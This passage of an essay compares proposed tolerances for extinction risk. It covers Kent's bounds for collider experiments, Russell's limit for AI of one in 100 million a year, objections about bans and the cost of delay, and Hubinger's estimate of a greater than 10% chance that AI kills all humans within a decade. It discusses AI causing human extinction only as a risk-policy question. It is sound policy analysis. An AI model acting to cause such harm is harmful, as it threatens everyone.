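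A bound is the highest risk consistent with the evidence, so the multiplication doesn't predict that 166 people will die. The true risk may well be zero. Kent argued that anyone who relies on the bound alone has to be willing to go ahead even if the risk is that high. To bring expected deaths below one today, the bound would have to be under about 1 in 8.3 billion.

Kent compared the bounds with official policy and arrived at a much stricter limit. Under British guidance on nuclear waste, operators were asked to keep reducing the yearly risk until it fell below one in a million, for accidents that would typically kill about five people. An extinction risk with the same expected deaths would be about 10^-15 a year. If humanity could otherwise survive for a billion years, extinction would also prevent about 10^17 future lives, which tightens the limit to 10^-22. Any arbitrariness in the original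 one-in-a-million threshold carries over to these limits, and Kent didn't expect people to agree on a single number. He mainly wanted them to debate acceptable limits before an experiment, with the help of experts who had no stake in it.

The American judge Richard Posner wanted a federal board that could forbid research creating "an undue risk to human survival", as *Accelerator Disaster Scenarios, the Unabomber, and Scientific Risks* (2008) recounts. The board would have had to decide how much risk was undue.

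### Russell's limit: one in 100 million a year

In *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks* (2025), the computer scientist Stuart Russell bases the acceptable chance of AI causing human extinction on the acceptable chance of a nuclear meltdown, which he puts at one in ten million a year. Extinction is worse, so he concludes that its acceptable chance must be between one in 100 million and one in a billion.

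Russell's answer depends heavily on the nuclear figure he starts from. Engels and colleagues cite an American limit of 1 in 10,000 a year for damage to a reactor's core. Starting there, Russell's reasoning would give a limit between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million, a thousand times laxer than his own answer. His second step is also loose, because it treats extinction as only ten to a hundred times worse than a meltdown. If a meltdown killed 10,000 people, extinction would kill 830,000 times as many, and tightening the limit in proportion to deaths, from his own nuclear figure, would give about 1 in 8 trillion.

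Russell also said that present AI systems are 100,000 to a million times too dangerous. This is correct if they carry an extinction risk of about 1 in 1,000 a year. The article quotes higher estimates of the risk of catastrophe from company heads, including 10% from Sundar Pichai of Google and 25% from Dario Amodei of Anthropic, but gives no period for them. A 10% risk over a century would be about 1 in 1,000 a year.

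Russell's range seems best read as an illustration of how far the estimates are from any plausible limit. In February 2026 he asked governments to "set acceptable levels of risk for each type of consequence", according to NDTV.

### Whether such a limit is a ban

One objection is that nobody could show that an AI system meets a limit this low, so the limit would ban the technology. The physicists had a well-tested theory and a natural experiment, the Moon. AI developers have no natural experiment, and their theories of how trained models behave are much weaker. Even a very good safety argument might not be enough. Suppose a team's argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a serious mistake, and that the system would then have a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing extinction. That alone makes the risk one in a million, a hundred times Russell's laxer figure.

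For now the objection is correct, at least for superintelligence. Russell probably wouldn't mind, since in October 2025 he signed a letter calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. Kent answered a similar complaint about colliders by arguing that physicists had hardly tried to lower their bounds on the risk, and that more theoretical work and cautious preliminary experiments could have lowered them a great deal before the full experiment began. By the same logic, an AI ban would last until researchers had better evidence. But they might never have evidence good enough to meet a limit of one in 100 million, and Kent accepted that a policy nobody could apply consistently would need rethinking.

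The objection is stronger against a particular number than against having a limit. Regulators would need far less evidence to reject a system with a 1% risk than to certify a system with a risk of one in 100 million.

### Benefits and the cost of delay

Another objection is that expected deaths leave out what people gain by taking the risk. Kent called this "partially fair", but replied that his comparison with 120 certain deaths already allows for the benefits, because a government would have weighed them and still refused. He added that benefits can justify a risk but can't make it negligible, and the physicists had claimed it was negligible.

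Advanced AI could bring much larger benefits than a collider. Suppose that if it were delayed by a year, a million people would die because new medicines arrived later. Counting only people alive today, going ahead without the delay would be expected to save more lives than it took as long as it raised the risk of extinction by less than about 1 in 8,300. That limit is about 12,000 times as high as one in 100 million, so the objection could justify a much higher limit than Russell's.

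It does much less to justify a 10% risk, which amounts to 830 million expected deaths. That is about as many people as die from all causes in 13 years. Even if a year's delay for safety research reduced the risk only from 10% to 9%, it would save 83 million lives in expectation.

Delay could also leave people exposed to other dangers, such as a pandemic that AI might have helped to stop. If AI lowered the chance of extinction from other causes by 1 in 1,000, it could add nearly that much risk and still leave humanity safer. A weaker argument, which Kent rejected, is that a new risk is acceptable if it is smaller than a natural one. He estimated the chance of extinction by asteroid at between one in 100 million and one in a billion a year, which happens to match Russell's range. But the fact that everyone dies eventually would hardly excuse an industry that killed 10,000 people a year.

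### Hubinger's estimate: above 10% within a decade

In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could cause human extinction. *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), a Center for AI Safety newsletter, describes the surge of public attention that followed. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon. He wrote of the chance that AI kills all humans: "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade" (quoted in Axios, *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, 2026). He added that the company didn't yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, though he considers current models low-risk.

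Spread evenly over the decade, 10% is about 1 in 95 a year, roughly a million times Russell's laxer limit. But Hubinger gave an estimate and Russell a tolerance. An estimate is a belief about how likely something is and can change with new evidence, whereas a tolerance is a decision about how much risk to accept, which also depends on how bad the outcome is, who benefits and who has agreed to the risk. Hubinger didn't write that 10% was acceptable, and his job at Anthropic doesn't show that he thinks so, because he may believe his work lowers the risk.

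The table applies the expected-deaths calculation to today's population.

| Figure | What it is | Chance of extinction | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compton, as reported by Buck | Tolerance | 3 in a million, for one test | about 25,000 |
| Dar and colleagues, collider | Upper bound | 2 in 100 million over ten years | 166 |
| Kent, from nuclear waste policy | Tolerance | 10^-15 a year | about 8 per million years |
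| Russell | Tolerance | 1 in a billion to 1 in 100 million a year | 8 to 83 a year |
| Hubinger | Estimate | more than 10% within a decade | more than 830 million |

*AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (Axios, 2026) suggests that inside an AI company, a "10%" chance of extinction can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty, although almost nobody would accept a 10% risk from a plane or a nuclear reactor. In *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, Gold (2026) objects to giving any number. He argues that the public takes it for an expert's estimate, even though no field has a track record of predicting extinction by AI.

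Gold is right that the 10% isn't a measurement. But even if Hubinger's figure were a thousand times too high, the risk would be about 1 in 100,000 a year, still a thousand times Russell's laxer limit. The risk would meet that limit only if it were close to zero, as the AI researcher Yann LeCun believes it is. Gold's objection applies to that belief too, because no field has a track record of showing that a new technology can't cause extinction.
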